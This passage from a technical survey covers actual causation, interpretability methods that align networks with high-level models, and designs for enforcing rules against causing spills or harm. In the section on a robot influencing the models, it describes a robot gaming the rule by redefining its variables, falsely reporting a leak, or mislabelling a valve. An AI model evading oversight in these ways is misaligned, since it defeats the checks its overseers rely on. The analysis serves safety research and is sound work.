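The 2024 theorem determines the direction only if the agent copes with changes to every relevant variable. A robot that copes with all changes to the valves and the spill, but not with a blocked pipe, could have learned either the manager's model of the tank or the software's, since both give the same results under all those changes. Its decisions would not reveal whether it takes valve 2 to have contributed to the spill. Even knowing all the probabilities under every intervention may not settle a verdict in a single context. In the earlier example of a bit that is copied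 or inverted depending on a coin flip, two models gave the same probabilities under every intervention but differed on every verdict.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Looking inside the network might reveal which variables it uses. The standard method is distributed alignment search, developed by Geiger and colleagues. Researchers propose a high-level model of how the network solves a task, then look for each of the model's variables in the network's activations, the numbers its units pass on. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes and criticizes this method.

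A concept rarely has a unit to itself, so the method first redescribes the activations. An alignment map is an invertible function that turns the activations of a layer into the same number of new variables. Each high-level variable then gets its own cell of new variables, as in a constructive abstraction. The test for one high-level variable has five steps:

1. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and record the activations of the chosen layer.
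2. Apply the alignment map to both sets of activations.
3. In the base's new variables, replace the contents of the high-level variable's cell by the source's contents.
4. Undo the map and let the network finish its computation from the altered activations.
5. Compare the output with that of the high-level model when it runs on the base input with this variable set to its source value.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the two outputs match. The search adjusts the alignment map to raise this accuracy on training pairs, and the researchers report the accuracy on new pairs.

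Sutter and colleagues use a larger version of the logic circuit from the earlier section on transfer for their main test. Each of the four inputs is now a vector of four numbers, and the answer is still "yes" if both pairs are equal or neither is. Suppose that only the last two vectors are equal in the base input, so the answer is "no", and that the first two are equal in the source input. Transferring the value of the variable for the first pair from source to base changes the high-level model's answer to "yes". The test is whether the network's answer changes too.

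A small three-layer network reached over 99% accuracy on this task. When the maps could only rotate the activations, interchange-intervention accuracy was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests that the two equalities are harder to separate there. An alternative high-level model, which copies the first vector and computes the answer from it, scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

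The swaps have the same form as the tests for an actual cause. To carry out a witness, we copy the contents of the candidate's cell from a source input and restore the base input's contents in the cells of the variables we hold fixed. The new contents must occur for some input, which is no loss for a yes-or-no variable that takes both values. But the method tests only variables in the proposed high-level model. Activations outside every cell are dropped variables, and the swaps never deliberately hold them fixed.

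### Matching any network to any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of abstraction requires the alignment map to be simple. Sutter and colleagues prove that with unrestricted maps, any network can be matched perfectly to any high-level model of its task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
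- In every layer, some activations produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each high-level variable a cell.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why the result holds. Since the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute the value of any high-level variable from them. After a swap, the inverse of the map can return activations that produce the required output, because such activations always exist. The map then acts as a lookup table and does the computation that the test attributes to the network.

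Suppose a network has learned to predict when the tank spills. The software's model of the tank and a mirror image of it, in which opening valve 2 keeps the first pipe shut, give the same spills for the same valve settings. If the network meets the assumptions, each model therefore has an alignment map with perfect accuracy. But when both valves are open, the software's model implies that valve 1 alone caused the spill, while the mirror image implies that valve 2 alone did. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't show which verdict matches how the network represents the plant.

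The theorem shows that such maps exist, but not that anyone could learn one from limited data or that a learned one would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues call these maps a form of extreme overfitting. They therefore tested whether flexible maps work in practice, using reversible neural networks as alignment maps.

On the equality task, the flexible maps reached nearly perfect accuracy in all three layers, so the drop in the third layer disappeared. They also reached over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. The rival model that copies the first vector still scored about 50%, but further tests suggested that this was because the map was too small, since the network's activations do contain the first vector.

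In the second task, a language model predicts the next word after "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should be "Juana". The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the second sentence begins with the first name or the second. Sutter and colleagues tried to match this high-level model to language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

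| Language model | Can it do the task? | Accuracy with a flexible map |
|---|---|---|
| Any size, random weights | No | 100% |
| 31 or 70 million parameters, trained | No | Below the score with random weights |
| 410 million parameters, early in training | No | Nearly perfect |
| 410 million parameters, fully trained | Yes | Nearly perfect |

The theorem doesn't cover the first three rows, because it assumes that the network solves the task. A flexible map can evidently supply behavior that the network lacks. If a network with random weights can score 100%, the same score for a trained network is no evidence that it represents the sentence as the high-level model does.

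### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, and the language-model experiment gives it some support. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model with 410 million parameters, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's learning of the task. So a linear map's accuracy, unlike a flexible map's, depends on what the network has learned. But the remedy assumes that networks encode concepts linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts in other ways. Researchers then have to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do this.

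*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids the choice by not learning a map. It simplifies a network by keeping some activations and replacing the mechanisms of others. The remaining activations are the high-level variables, so the abstraction map only returns their values, and setting one of them is the same intervention in both models. This prevents a flexible map from creating a match. However, the high-level variables are units of the network, and nothing ensures that any of them corresponds to "valve 2 is open".

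A linear map can also create a false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a thought experiment in which an English language model chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose we add a unit that records the subject's gender and connects to nothing later in the network. This unit can't affect the output, but a linear map can make it seem to.

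For example, let G be the added unit, with the value −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let N be an activation that makes the verb plural if positive and singular if negative, with the value −0.4 for both subjects. Let A = G + N and B = N − G, so that N = (A + B)/2.

| | G | N | A | B | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −0.4 | −1.4 | 0.6 | Singular |
| "The woman" | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −1.4 | Singular |
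| "The man", with A from "the woman" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Plural |

The variable A distinguishes men from women, and transferring it changes the verb. If we label it "gender of the subject", the transfer suggests that the model gives women plural verbs. In the new variables, A = −1.4 is an actual cause of the singular verb by the 2015 definition. In the original variables, G = −1 is not a cause, because no change to G affects the verb. The verdict about A is correct, but the label hides the fact that A partly consists of N.

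Sutter and Yao's group call such a variable a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever one direction in the activations separates the inputs into two groups, another, possibly unrelated, direction controls the output, and the groups are tightly clustered enough relative to the distance the swap must cover. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

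In the grammar example, we could detect the mistake by running the network on a sentence about a woman and finding a singular verb. This check fails if the high-level model gives the right answer on every ordinary input, as it does in their second case. There, Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, answers questions such as "The sum of 27 and 64 is". The high-level model is the school method of addition, in which one variable records whether to carry a one. If we take this variable's value from a source sum that carries nothing, such as 18 + 11, the answer to 27 + 64 should drop from 91 to 81.

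Rotations alone could not locate the carry variable in this model. When the researchers also allowed a linear map on two of the rotated dimensions, the swaps changed the answers as predicted in many cases. Deleting these two dimensions from the activations lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The two dimensions can therefore control the answer, but the model adds almost as accurately without them.

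Sutter and Yao's group acknowledge that language models can compensate for deleted parts, so the small drop is strong evidence but not proof. A plot of the two dimensions supports the same conclusion. The direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one is at right angles to the direction that changes the answer. In subject-verb agreement, where the subject's number is a genuine feature, the two directions can be aligned. The group could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a carry in the school method never does.

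Researchers had already disagreed about such cases. Makelov and colleagues argued that a swap can give an illusion of understanding if it uses directions that the rest of the network ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along such directions. *Parasite Features* argues instead that the fault lies in joining two directions that operate independently when nobody intervenes. Sutter and colleagues admit that independence is hard to define within a neural network, and offer only sufficient conditions for it.

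Causal verdicts depend on the network's unaltered runs as much as on its altered ones. High accuracy shows that we can change the output through a variable. To say that the variable's value, understood as its label suggests, caused the output of an unaltered run, we also need to know that the network computes the variable from the facts the label describes and uses it in that run.

### Concepts without a clear counterpart

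There may also be no definite map to find. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its own model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and argues that the agent needs a well-defined procedure for resolving it before it can plan.

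Suppose a robot's first model has the variable "spill", and a later one tracks the position of every cubic centimeter of liquid. In every accident the robot has seen, at least ten liters reached the floor. "Some liquid reached the floor" and "at least one liter reached the floor" are then equally good translations of "spill" into the later model. If half a liter drips from a valve that the robot opened, the robot caused a spill under the first translation, but under the second there was no spill for it to cause.

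John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) raises the same difficulty for human goals. People care about things they do not observe directly but infer using their own models of the world. The manager wants to prevent spills, and a spill sensor's reading matters to her only as evidence. To give a machine her goal, we have to identify what "spill" refers to in her model and find what corresponds to it in the machine's model or in the world. Since her model is imperfect, there may be no exact match.

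*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, is about how to get answers from an AI system when its world model does contain a match for a human concept. In the main example, the system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. Thieves might tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks normal but the diamond is gone. The system's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone. The problem is to train a reporter, an addition to the system that truthfully answers questions about this state.

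If the reporter is trained on cases in which people know the right answer, two kinds of reporter would do equally well. One translates the system's knowledge into human terms, and the other works out what a person would conclude from the cameras. Their answers differ only when people are mistaken, and the training data contain no labels that correct such mistakes. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* examines a series of training strategies and describes a way each could fail. As with alignment maps, several translations pass every available test.

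The two reporters can also agree on every question about the valves and the spill but disagree about causes. Suppose both valves were open when the tank spilled, and the manager cannot see the flow through the second pipe. A reporter that imitates her would answer that valve 2 was part of the cause. A reporter that translates the system's knowledge could answer that nothing flowed through the second pipe, so valve 2 did not contribute. If the training questions cover only what she can check, they do not favor either reporter.

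### When translation is guaranteed

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model, whatever that model looks like. The two agents make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them by different hidden variables, called latents. Each agent's latent must satisfy mediation, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the latent. The first agent's latent must also satisfy redundancy, meaning that X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂ alone. A latent with both properties is called a natural latent.

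Suppose two cameras film opposite sides of the tank, and any spill reaches both sides. The manager's latent is whether there is a spill. It satisfies redundancy because either picture alone shows whether there is one. It satisfies mediation if, once we know whether there is a spill, one picture gives no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the manager's latent is then a function of any latent the robot might use that satisfies mediation, so if we knew the robot's latent, we could work out whether there is a spill.

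This is because both pictures contain the information about the spill, and by mediation the robot's latent must capture all the information they share. If the manager's latent satisfies mediation, redundancy is necessary for the guarantee as well as sufficient. The robot could use the first picture itself as its latent, since the two pictures are trivially independent given the first. For the guarantee to hold, the manager's latent must then be a function of the first picture, and by the same reasoning it must be a function of the second.

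If both pictures also show how large the spill is, "there is a spill" no longer satisfies mediation, because even when we know there is a spill, a large puddle in one picture makes a large puddle in the other more probable. The concept is still redundant, which is all the first half of the argument requires of the manager's concept, so the robot's latent still determines whether there is a spill.

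The theorems tolerate small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits of remaining uncertainty. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then repeats the process. Knowing the second batch of flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, compared with 1 bit for a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

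Many concepts do not meet the theorem's conditions. If a single meter records the flow through the second pipe and no other observation depends on that flow, then no second observation determines it, and the theorem does not guarantee that the robot's model contains anything corresponding to it. With two meters at different points on the pipe, either reading would determine the flow, and any robot whose latents explained why the meters agree would have to represent the flow in some form. The guarantee also requires the robot and the manager to make the same predictions about the two observations.

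These conditions concern only probabilities, not interventions, so a translation they guarantee need not preserve causal verdicts. Suppose a control room has two warning lamps that are always either both on or both off. In the manager's model, a hidden variable for high pressure in the tank turns on both lamps. In the robot's model, lamp 1 operates a hidden relay, and the relay turns on lamp 2. Both models give probability 1/2 to both lamps being on and 1/2 to both being off. In each model, the hidden variable satisfies mediation and redundancy, so each hidden variable is a function of the other, and high pressure corresponds exactly to a closed relay.

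Now suppose both lamps are on. In the robot's model, lamp 1 being on is an actual cause of lamp 2 being on, because switching off lamp 1 opens the relay. In the manager's model it is not a cause, because the pressure keeps lamp 2 on whatever happens to lamp 1. The two agents would agree about what the lamps will show as long as nobody interferes with them, so their disagreement would appear only if somebody disconnected lamp 1 or asked them what would happen if somebody did.

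## Enforcing a causal requirement across two models

Suppose a robot at the plant must follow the rule "your action must not be an actual cause of a spill". A supervisor can check many rules against a log of events. For example, the robot's recorded positions are enough to tell whether it stayed out of a forbidden room. But whether the robot followed a causal rule also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which no log contains.

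### Why a log cannot settle the verdict

Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, in *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems*, prove this for systems that keep responding to inputs, such as controllers. Their proof compares two systems, which we can describe as plants. In plant A, the tank overflows after one minute whatever anyone does. Plant B is the same, except that pressing a button in the first minute prevents the overflow. If nobody presses the button in either plant, both tanks overflow and the logs are identical, but the failure to press the button is a cause of the overflow only in plant B.

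No condition on logs is met by all of a plant's possible logs exactly when the failure to press the button is a cause. The failure is a cause in plant B, so all of plant B's logs would meet such a condition. Every log that plant A can produce is also possible in plant B, so plant A's logs would meet it too, even though the failure is not a cause in plant A.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) cites Schneider's result that a monitor can enforce a rule only if each violation can be detected from some initial part of the run. The two plants' logs are the same at every moment, so a monitor that has access only to the log can't tell a violation from a run that follows the rule.

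A monitor that has a model of the plant as well as the log can check whether inputs caused outputs. Coenen and colleagues give a procedure that decides whether one pattern of inputs caused a pattern of outputs, if the system has finitely many states and the trace, their term for the log, eventually repeats. The procedure makes a copy of the system for each position in the trace and adds inputs that can reset any output to its actual value at that moment. Resetting an output serves the same purpose as holding a variable fixed in a witness.

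They illustrate the method with an arbiter, a component that grants two users access to a shared resource. A faulty arbiter grants each user access in turn, regardless of requests. If we delete user 1's requests from its trace, user 1 still gets the same grants, so the requests did not cause them. With a correct arbiter, user 1 might make two requests in a row and receive one grant. Without the first request, the second would produce a grant one step later. If we reset that later grant to its actual value, "no grant", user 1 receives no grant at all, which shows that the first request was the cause.

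The choice of variables still matters. A reset can send the system to any state that has the right outputs, so the analysis is less precise if several internal states have the same outputs. Coenen and colleagues suggest adding outputs that reveal the internal state.

### A valve and a leak

Consider a new tank, which can empty onto the floor in two ways. The robot may open a valve at the bottom, or the tank may leak. The manager's model has a variable V for the open valve, L for the leak and S for the spill, with S = V ∨ L. The robot's model also records which of the two emptied the tank. Let EV be 1 if the liquid left through the valve, and EL be 1 if it left through the leak. Then S = EV ∨ EL, and the other equations depend on which came first:

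- Leak first: EL = L and EV = V ∧ ¬EL.
- Valve first: EV = V and EL = L ∧ ¬EV.

Substituting for EV and EL gives S = V ∨ L in both cases. The manager's model is therefore a constructive abstraction of the robot's, and it cannot represent the order of events.

Suppose the robot opens the valve and the tank also leaks. The table shows the status of the robot's action under the 2015 definition.

| What happened | Manager's model | Robot's model |
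|---|---|---|
| The leak emptied the tank, then the robot opened the valve | Part of a cause | Not part of a cause |
| The valve emptied the tank, then the leak started | Part of a cause | Cause by itself |
| The robot opened the valve and there was no leak | Cause by itself | Cause by itself |

The first two rows have the same structure as the two throws at the bottle. If the leak came first, the floor stays dry when we hold EV at 0 and remove the leak. The leak is then a cause by itself, and the valve is not part of that cause.

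The rule "must not be an actual cause" has a strict and a lenient reading. The strict reading forbids the robot from being any part of a cause. In the manager's model, the robot then breaks the rule if it opens the valve of an empty tank, perhaps to flush the pipe, after a leak has already caused the spill. The lenient reading only forbids the robot from being a cause by itself. In the manager's model, this allows the robot to empty a full tank as long as a leak follows. The lenient reading also fails if two robots each open a valve on the same tank, since each is only part of a cause and neither breaks the rule.

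The robot usually has to decide before it knows whether or when the tank will leak. Suppose the tank leaks before the robot acts with probability 0.3, leaks afterwards with probability 0.2, and otherwise doesn't leak. If the robot always opens the valve, the probability of a violation is as follows.

| Rule | Manager's model | Robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: not a cause by itself | 0.5 | 0.7 |
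| Strict: not part of a cause | 1 | 0.7 |

If the manager tolerated a probability of up to 0.6, the robot could open the valve only under the lenient rule in her own model.

### Causal definitions of harm

"Do not cause harm" is a more general requirement of the same kind, and several researchers have formalized it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give each outcome a utility and also set a default utility, which is what the person could reasonably expect. An event harms the person if two conditions hold:

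- **H1.** The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
- **H2.** The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one, by the 2015 definition.

The harm is strict if, in addition, simply replacing the event by that alternative would not have led to a worse outcome.

One of their examples has the same structure as the valve and the leak. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits him that would have killed him anyway. In a model with only the heart attack, the cannonball and the death, the heart attack is not a cause by itself, because he would have died without it. When they add a variable for each way of dying, the heart attack becomes a cause by itself and therefore a harm.

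In another example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and drives into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. Had it done nothing, it would have hit the other car and injured him more severely. The model has separate variables for hitting the fence and hitting the other car. If we hold "hits the car" at its actual value, "no", and let the self-driving car do nothing, Bob is unhurt. Driving into the fence therefore harmed him, but not strictly, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If the variable for the self-driving car's action includes alerting Bob as a third value, the harm is strict. The manufacturer and Bob disagree about the range of this variable, and Beckers and colleagues do not expect there to be a unique correct model that would settle the matter.

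Whether the car harmed Bob also depends on including the two collision variables. If we drop them by substitution, the only alternative to hitting the fence is doing nothing, which leads to the worse injury, so H2 fails. In this coarser model, the car did not harm Bob. A rule against harm therefore has the same difficulty as the rule about spills, and it also requires choosing a default. If a leak was certain to wet the floor, the manager could take a wet floor as the default. H1 then fails, and a robot that empties the tank before the leak does no harm.

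Beckers and colleagues note that deciding whether an event caused harm is at least as hard as deciding actual causation, which is intractable in general. They expect the models people use to judge harm to be small enough that every possibility can be checked. A robot's own world model may be too large for that.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, judge harm against a default action instead of a default utility. In the basic version of their definition, harm depends only on whether the person would have been better off under the default action. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes writing a causal definition of harm into a safety specification and verifying it against a world model, but explains causation by the same simple comparison. By that test, a robot that opens the valve just before a leak does not cause the wet floor in either model, because the floor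 would have been wet anyway. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), also by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, defines the amount of harm as roughly the difference between the default utility and the actual utility.

### Four ways to enforce the rule

The manager could check the robot's actions in her own model, check them in the robot's, forbid whatever counts as a violation in either, or refine her model whenever the two disagree. To compare these designs, we also need a case where the detailed model gives the worse verdict. Suppose the tank is leaking into a pipe that ends on the floor, and the robot redirects the liquid into another pipe that also ends there. In the manager's model, redirecting has no effect on the spill. The robot's model has a variable for the flow in each pipe, so redirecting by itself counts as a cause of the spill, as flipping the switch counted as a cause of the train's arrival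 in the railway example.

| Design | Opens valve after the leak | Opens valve before the leak | Redirects the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's model, strict rule | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Manager's model, lenient rule | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Robot's model, either rule | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Forbid if either model shows a violation, strict rule | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
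| Forbid if either model shows a violation, lenient rule | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

**Judging in the manager's model** guarantees that the rule means what she takes it to mean. The abstraction map only has to translate what actually happened into her variables. Her equations supply the counterfactuals, so the robot's model can be opaque. But the strict rule then forbids flushing the pipe of an empty tank, and the lenient rule fails to catch a robot that empties a tank ahead of a leak.

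**Judging in the robot's model** takes account of which process did the damage. The map must identify the robot's action and the spill among the robot's variables, but it doesn't need to identify the leak. If the map is an exact constructive abstraction, the downward argument also guarantees that when no set of events in the action's cell is a cause of the spill in the robot's model, the action isn't a cause by itself in the manager's model. The action may still be part of a joint cause there, as when the leak comes first. This design needlessly forbids redirecting the leak.

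The manager also needs access to the robot's model, because watching the robot is not enough. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system that correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions, and ask what its behavior reveals about the harm it expects to do. Let q be the probability of a good outcome if it acts, and q₀ the probability if it takes the default action. It expects some probability h that acting turns a good outcome into a bad one. By their definition of harm, all we can infer is that

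max(0, q₀ − q) ≤ h ≤ min(q₀, 1 − q).

(Their theorem is printed with q in place of 1 − q, which must be a mistake, because an action would then usually count as harmful compared with itself.) If the floor stays dry half the time whether or not the robot opens the valve, h can be anything from 0, if the robot takes the valve to be irrelevant, to 0.5, if it takes the valve to decide the outcome every time.

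**Forbidding an action if either model shows a violation** catches every violation that either design above would catch, but it also combines their needless prohibitions. It doesn't need an exact abstraction, as long as both models identify the action and the spill correctly. Under the strict rule, it forbids all three actions in the table. Under the lenient rule, if the abstraction is exact, every violation in the manager's model is also one in the robot's, by the downward argument, so her model is useful only as a safeguard against errors in the map.

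**Refining the manager's model** means adding a variable from the robot's model when the verdicts differ. Once her model records how the tank emptied, she can check the robot's witness herself, and she would presumably accept that the valve was harmless after the leak and harmful before it. This design relies most heavily on the map, because someone has to find a human meaning for the new variable. It also lacks the one-way guarantee of abstraction-refinement, because the manager's model drops facts that the test holds fixed, so a positive verdict in her model may be wrong until she refines it.

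Refinement also needs a stopping rule, since adding more variables may change the verdict again. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* offers one for the 2005 definition, based on normality. Under suitable assumptions about which situations are normal, adding variables can turn a cause into a non-cause but never the reverse, so the verdict changes at most once.

Under the 2015 definition, taking normality into account may undo the benefit of refining the model. Suppose the manager rejects any witness that is less normal than what actually happened. Redirecting the leak stops being a cause, because its witness has a leak whose liquid enters neither pipe. But the witness for the robot that opened the valve first has a full, leaking tank that does not empty, which seems no more normal. If she rejects that witness too, neither the valve nor the leak is a cause by itself.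 Removing both is perfectly normal and keeps the floor dry, so they are jointly a cause whichever came first. Her refined model then gives the verdicts she started with.

### If the robot can influence the models

All four designs assume that the robot has no control over the models or the map. Suppose instead that it can choose the variables of its own model, and it opens the valve before the leak. It could replace EV and EL with a single variable B, "the valve is open and there is no leak", and use the equation S = L ∨ B. This is the last row of the forest fire table, with the valve in place of the match. In this model, the leak is a cause by itself, and the valve is not even part of a cause.

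The new model makes the same predictions as the old one about the valve, the leak and the spill under every intervention on those three, so testing these predictions would not reveal the change. To detect it, someone would have to check what B corresponds to in the plant, for instance by measuring the flow through the valve.

If training penalizes a robot whenever its own model shows that the robot caused a spill, changing the model so that it no longer shows this lowers the penalty as effectively as changing the robot's behavior. Training can therefore change the model in this way even if the robot doesn't intend it.

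If the manager judges in her own model, the robot can't gain by changing its variables, but it may gain by influencing the map or the facts. Under the lenient rule, if the robot falsely reports a leak or gets somebody else to make a real one, what was a cause by itself becomes part of a joint cause. Neither works under the strict rule, but the robot could still classify a half-open valve as closed.

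If the robot supplies the new variables, refinement is open to both kinds of influence, since B could be one of them. Under the strict rule, forbidding an action if either model shows a violation is more robust, because the open valve is still part of a cause in the manager's model whatever variables the robot chooses. Her protection then depends on a model and a map that somebody else maintains, and on her willingness to accept the needless prohibitions.

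### Systems that come close

No published system appears to enforce a rule about actual causes, either in one model or across two. The nearest one, described in *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026), checks average effects. It is a verifier that decides whether a language-model agent may carry out an action such as adding an index to a database. The verifier uses a causal graph fixed in advance to work out whether past data can reveal the action's effect. If they can, it allows the action only if a cautious estimate of the benefit is high enough and the cost is low enough. In one example, the estimated saving from the index is 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower confidence bound of 2.85, so the action goes ahead. If a hidden common cause might distort the data, the verifier calls for an experiment when the action is cheap and reversible, and otherwise abstains.

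In simulated tests with 1,890 cases, the verifier never allowed a harmful action. Its accuracy was 84.9% on data designed to mislead through hidden causes. Claude Sonnet, a language model that reasoned step by step about the same graphs, still allowed harmful actions in 1.0% of cases.

An average effect can differ from an actual-cause verdict. If a leak always follows within a minute and would wet the floor anyway, opening the valve has no effect on whether the floor gets wet, although in the robot's model it is a cause every time. Still, Rovai's rule for several candidate graphs resembles the design that forbids an action if either model shows a violation, because the verifier allows an action only if the estimate passes under every graph. This keeps the chance of allowing a harmful action below a chosen limit, provided that the true graph is among the candidates. Rovai tested the verifier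 with only one graph at a time. The guarantee depends on a correct graph, but Rovai leaves protections for the graph, such as version control and digital signatures, outside the system.

Other work covers parts of the problem:

- **Training.** *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the counterfactual harm in each data point, subtracts a penalty for it, and trains a policy on the adjusted outcomes. In simulations this reduced harm while keeping outcomes relatively good. The method does not test for actual causes.
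- **Diagnosis.** Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations*, compute actual causes of security violations in hardware designs after a checker has found them. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* does the same for safety violations in simulated controllers, and leaves its use in training agents to future work.
- **Learning.** *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024) infers actual causes in simulated environments, mainly to help agents explore and to explain what they do.
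- **Proof before action.** *Proof-Carrying Contracts* requires a proof that an agent's action satisfies a formal contract, relative to chosen models of the agent's tools. A separate program can write the proof, so the supervisor need not know how the agent chose the action.

Even a system that intercepts every action may lack the facts needed for a causal verdict. *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that such systems often record who carried out an action more reliably than the chain of delegation behind it. If the robot opened the valve on another agent's instructions, a model built from these records could omit those instructions, and the other agent could not then count as a cause of the spill in that model.
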